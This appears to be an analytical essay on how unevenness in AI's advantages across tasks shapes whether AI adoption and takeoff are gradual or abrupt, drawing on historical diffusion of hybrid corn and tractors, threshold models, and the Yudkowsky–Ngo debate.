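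| AI on test tasks | Kinds of task | Measured: time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use | Horizons double every 3.6 months in software | None in a test | Unfinished |
| AI in US businesses | Firms and industries | Inferred | Unknown | Reorganizing and checking work | 9 years from 10% to 90% at the current pace |

Iowa's corn is the only case with the spread of advantage and the speed of adoption in the same units, and both figures are rough. Where the spread is inferred, some value will always reproduce the observed delay, so the slow adoption of factory motors, for example, is not evidence that uneven advantage slows adoption.

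In these cases, adoption usually began where the new technology's advantage was largest, as on rich corn land, on wheat farms and in big-city exchanges. The technology it replaced lasted longest where the advantage was small, as in western Kansas, or where one task still required it, as cultivating corn required horses. Kenya fits this pattern only if we count the cost of obtaining seed when measuring the advantage. AI adoption has followed the same order so far, with programmers far ahead of managers, but we can't infer its pace from that order.

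### How AI differs from corn and tractors

Each region had to wait for breeders to develop a hybrid corn suited to it. Griliches compared the year in which hybrids reached 10% of an area's corn acreage with the year in which they first clearly outyielded ordinary corn there. The rank correlation was 0.93, so areas switched in roughly the order in which breeders produced hybrids worth planting there. A new AI model doesn't need a separate version for each region. Existing users also get its new abilities without replacing anything, whereas a farmer with a Fordson tractor had to buy another tractor before he could cultivate corn.

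AI may still automate tasks one after another, since developers have made the most progress where answers are easy to check. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which data improves machines on tasks they already do and helps to automate new ones. Even when the economy eventually automates everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time, so the decline becomes very slow. For example, the share might be 50% in year 2, 10% in year 10 and still 1% in year 100. If it halved every year after year 2 instead, it would be below 1% by year 8. This theoretical result is about the last few percent of tasks and is compatible with the automated share rising quickly to 90%.

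AI is gaining on people much faster than older machines did. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in key American sectors, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Suppose machines' advantage varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms, so that a task one standard deviation above another has an advantage 65% larger. At 3 points a year, machines would take about 43 years to go from leading in 10% of tasks to leading in 90%. Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency grows by about 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, compared with 0.03 for the older machines. At that rate, the same transition would take 1.4 years. For it to take 43 years, AI's advantage would have to vary so much across tasks that one standard deviation was a factor of about four million.

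That comparison applies only to tasks that AI can already do at some price. When no available system can do a task, cheaper text doesn't help, and what matters is how fast AI improves at that task. A few fields where progress is slow, such as driving, could therefore keep people employed long after AI had taken over the rest.

Companies that use AI over the internet avoid most of the physical rebuilding that factories needed, but they still have to reorganize. *The Orchestration Gap* (2026) argues that automation stalls in complex industries for lack of orchestration rather than capability. Orchestration here means software that routes each case to the right step, blocks infeasible results and asks a person for approval where the rules require it. The paper proposes giving AI more autonomy in four stages, which sounds gradual, but nobody has measured how much each stage would save. If one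 supplier's orchestration software worked in most companies, many of them could also overcome this obstacle at about the same time.

Users can also change to suit the technology. Olmstead finds in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* that larger farms were more likely to buy tractors and that buying a tractor also led farms to grow. Gross cites a 1930 survey in which nearly a third of the farms visited had taken on more land because of the tractor. The simple threshold model treats each setting as fixed, so it overestimates how long a transition takes when users can reorganize to gain more from the technology. Companies can probably reorganize jobs around AI more easily than farmers could add land.

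Finally, AI already does some of the work of improving AI, whereas better corn didn't help anyone breed the next hybrid faster. AI Impacts wasn't persuaded by this argument for a jump, because positive feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate. It said it would reconsider if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. Such models now exist, but Tadepalli's is inconclusive. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that full automation of AI research would compress three to five years of progress into one, and gives a 10 to 20% chance to something much larger. Even at his central guess, a transition with four years left at the old pace would finish in about one.

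### Superhuman at most things before replacing anyone

So far, a wide spread has meant a longer transition. AI Impacts also describes an argument, called "uneven skills", in which a wide spread causes a jump. To replace a person, a system must be good enough at every skill the job requires. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, most of the others will be far better than a person's. A self-driving car that is safe enough to drive in all conditions might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could suddenly become safer when such cars become common.

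The jump is larger when AI's advantages vary more across skills. Suppose a job takes ten skills and AI's advantages on them follow a bell curve. When the weakest skill reaches human level, the average skill will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above it and the best about 3.1. With a hundred skills, the figures are 2.5 and 5.0.

AI Impacts gives two replies. First, new processes replace old ones all the time, so if this effect were strong, large jumps would be common, and they seem to be rare. Second, employers seldom have to replace all of a person's work at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate, for example, so self-driving cars will bring no sudden improvement in navigation. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, a published chat from 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues more generally that at any point, people will do whatever AI can't. If AI can do 5 of the 100 tasks in an industry,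 people do the other 95, and later 85, so the work never passes to AI all at once. Similarly, for well over a decade, horses did the work that tractors couldn't.

The reply fails where the person limits the speed of the whole process. As AI Impacts concedes, a computer that thinks fast but can't drive safely can't speed up a human driver. Suppose a piece of work has ten steps that must happen in order, and each takes a person an hour and an AI a minute.

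| Steps done by AI | Human work | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 5 | 5 hours | 5 hours 5 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| 10 | None | 10 minutes |

The need for human work falls by the same amount with each step, so employment declines gradually. The speed of the work rises almost ninefold over the first nine steps and then another sevenfold with the last one. This hardly matters for an insurance claim, but it matters a lot in AI research, where speed determines how soon the next model arrives.

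Handing work back and forth also adds work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. If an AI does a single step, a person has to check the result, but if it does several in a row, the person checks only the final output. Each additional step the AI does in a row therefore avoids a check but makes an error more likely.

An invented example shows how this can override comparative advantage. An analyst needs an hour to run an analysis and another hour to write the report on it. Checking an AI's output takes 20 minutes, and the AI tries again if the output is wrong. The AI gets the report right 90% of the time but the analysis only 30% of the time. Using the AI for the analysis alone would take about 67 minutes of checking on average, so the analyst is better off doing it by hand. But doing the analysis by hand and giving the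 AI the report takes 82 minutes in total, while giving the AI both and checking only the finished report takes 74, so the AI does the analysis too, even though the analyst is better at it.

The switch happens when the AI's success rate on the analysis passes 27%. The analyst runs every analysis just below that rate and none just above it, while the total time stays at 82 minutes. A small improvement in AI can therefore abruptly change who does which tasks without abruptly changing productivity.

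Demirer and colleagues tested the idea on lists of occupational tasks, combined with ratings of what AI could do and Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. Because an LLM had to put the occupational tasks in order, they repeated the tests on business processes that practitioners had documented step by step. In both, the steps done by AI came in unbroken runs more often than they would by chance. People were more likely to use AI for a given kind of step where they also used it for the neighboring ones. Where the steps that suit AI were scattered through the workflow, people used AI for fewer of them. These results support the model's account of where AI gets used, but they come from snapshots, so they can't show whether work shifts abruptly as AI improves.

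People may also get better at the tasks AI leaves to them. In *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a product's quality is the quality of all its tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that remain. Someone with ten tasks in a 40-hour week can give each four hours. After AI takes over nine, the last one gets all 40, and AI has to beat that more careful work to replace the person. This can keep the last task from being automated for a long time and raise wages in the meantime. It also means companies may automate several tasks together or none at all, even if AI improves smoothly.

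### Missing pieces and feedback loops

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI itself has thresholds, whatever employers do. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction. Adding a little uranium smoothly raises the number of new neutrons each neutron produces from just below one to just above one. After a thousand generations, an initial thousand neutrons will have died out if that number is 0.99, but grown to about 21 million if it is 1.01. An AI that helps to build better AI could pass a similar point even if its abilities improve only gradually.

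Their other argument is about missing pieces and builds on Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Several abilities may each have had to become good enough before the combination worked. AI might likewise lack one thing, such as long-term memory, and improve enormously once a laboratory supplies it. In the chat with Ngo, Yudkowsky similarly argues that scientific research needs all its pieces and makes no progress without one of them. On this view, a jagged AI that is excellent at nine abilities and very bad at the tenth could be closer to a jump than its average score suggests.

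Ngo thinks people weaken this effect. He argues that culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because no other intelligent species could teach them, whereas people can supply whatever an AI lacks. Yudkowsky partly agrees, but sees this as another reason for output to stay on trend until an AI can do without people. He expects companies to add one AI ability to an otherwise human industry, take the profit and stop there. If so, human help would make the early stages less noticeable without preventing the jump at the end.

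AI Impacts gives an economic reason to doubt that thresholds produce sudden gains in value. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 meters a second. Manufacturers would foresee this and spend heavily to reach that speed, so the first such gun would cost far more and its buyers would gain much less than a hundredfold. The argument depends on developers knowing where the threshold is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows this for AI, and if they are right, investment can't smooth out the gain in advance.

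Older technologies provide a rough base rate for abrupt progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. Five more brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. The rate for technology in general must be lower, because the researchers mostly chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*.

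In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's book hardly defends fast takeoff. She writes that AI progress has followed fairly predictable scaling laws, and that AI has spent plenty of time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein. This counts against Yudkowsky's earlier forecast that AI would cross that range quickly, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because a predictable curve can still be steep. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their case for danger depends only on AI eventually surpassing people, not on a fast takeoff. Collier thinks it does depend on a fast takeoff, since a gradual one would give people more than one chance to correct their mistakes.

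### When a wide spread makes takeoff gradual

The arguments for gradual change and for a jump both start from unevenness, but they differ on what must happen before a setting switches to AI. Let B be the average advantage AI must reach before a typical setting switches, and let σ be the standard deviation of that requirement across settings. If average advantage starts at zero and grows by v a year, the typical setting switches after B / v years. In the threshold model, the share of settings that have switched then takes 2.56 · σ / v years to go from 10% to 90%.

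σ is the spread across tasks if employers can hand over each task as soon as AI is better at it. If they must hand over whole jobs, σ instead depends on how much the last obstacle varies from job to job. σ can then be small even when AI is extremely uneven across tasks, because a weakness that affects every job equally raises B without changing σ.

In each row of the next table, AI's advantage has a standard deviation of 1 across tasks, and its average initially grows by 0.25 a year. Year 0 is when the average task reaches its break-even point.

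| How work passes to AI | 10% switched | 90% switched | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | Year −5.1 | Year 5.1 | 10 years |
| One task at a time, with progress ten times as fast once AI does 30% of tasks | Year −5.1 | Year −1.4 | 4 years |
| Whole jobs of ten tasks, each job with its own weakest task | Year 3.3 | Year 9.2 | 6 years |
| Whole jobs, all held back by one shared weakness (B = 2, σ = 0.2) | Year 7.0 | Year 9.0 | 2 years |

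The spread in AI's advantage across tasks is the same in every row, yet the transition takes two to ten years. A wide spread makes takeoff gradual if employers can divide the work, people can do the rest without slowing everything down, and AI progress stays at about the same pace. Users must also be able to tell which tasks AI does well, or they will wait and then hand over many tasks at once. A wide spread makes takeoff late and abrupt if tasks have to move to AI together and the same weakness holds back most jobs.

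AI faces some obstacles that are shared across occupations and others that are specific to each. Poor long-term memory affects almost any work that takes more than a few days, so solving it could quickly make AI competitive in many occupations. A shared weakness can disappear within months, as models' failure at unfamiliar games did. Physical work, licensing rules and awkward local records differ between a roofer, a surgeon and a grants office, so solving these problems for one does little for the others. A jump is therefore more plausible in work that people do entirely on a computer, and a gradual takeoff is more plausible across the economy as a whole.

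In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also expects large gains across the economy only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but adds that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner. An attacker needs to break only one link, so an AI that was superhuman at programming but mediocre at everything else, and therefore unable to run a bank, could still help an attacker disrupt the financial system.
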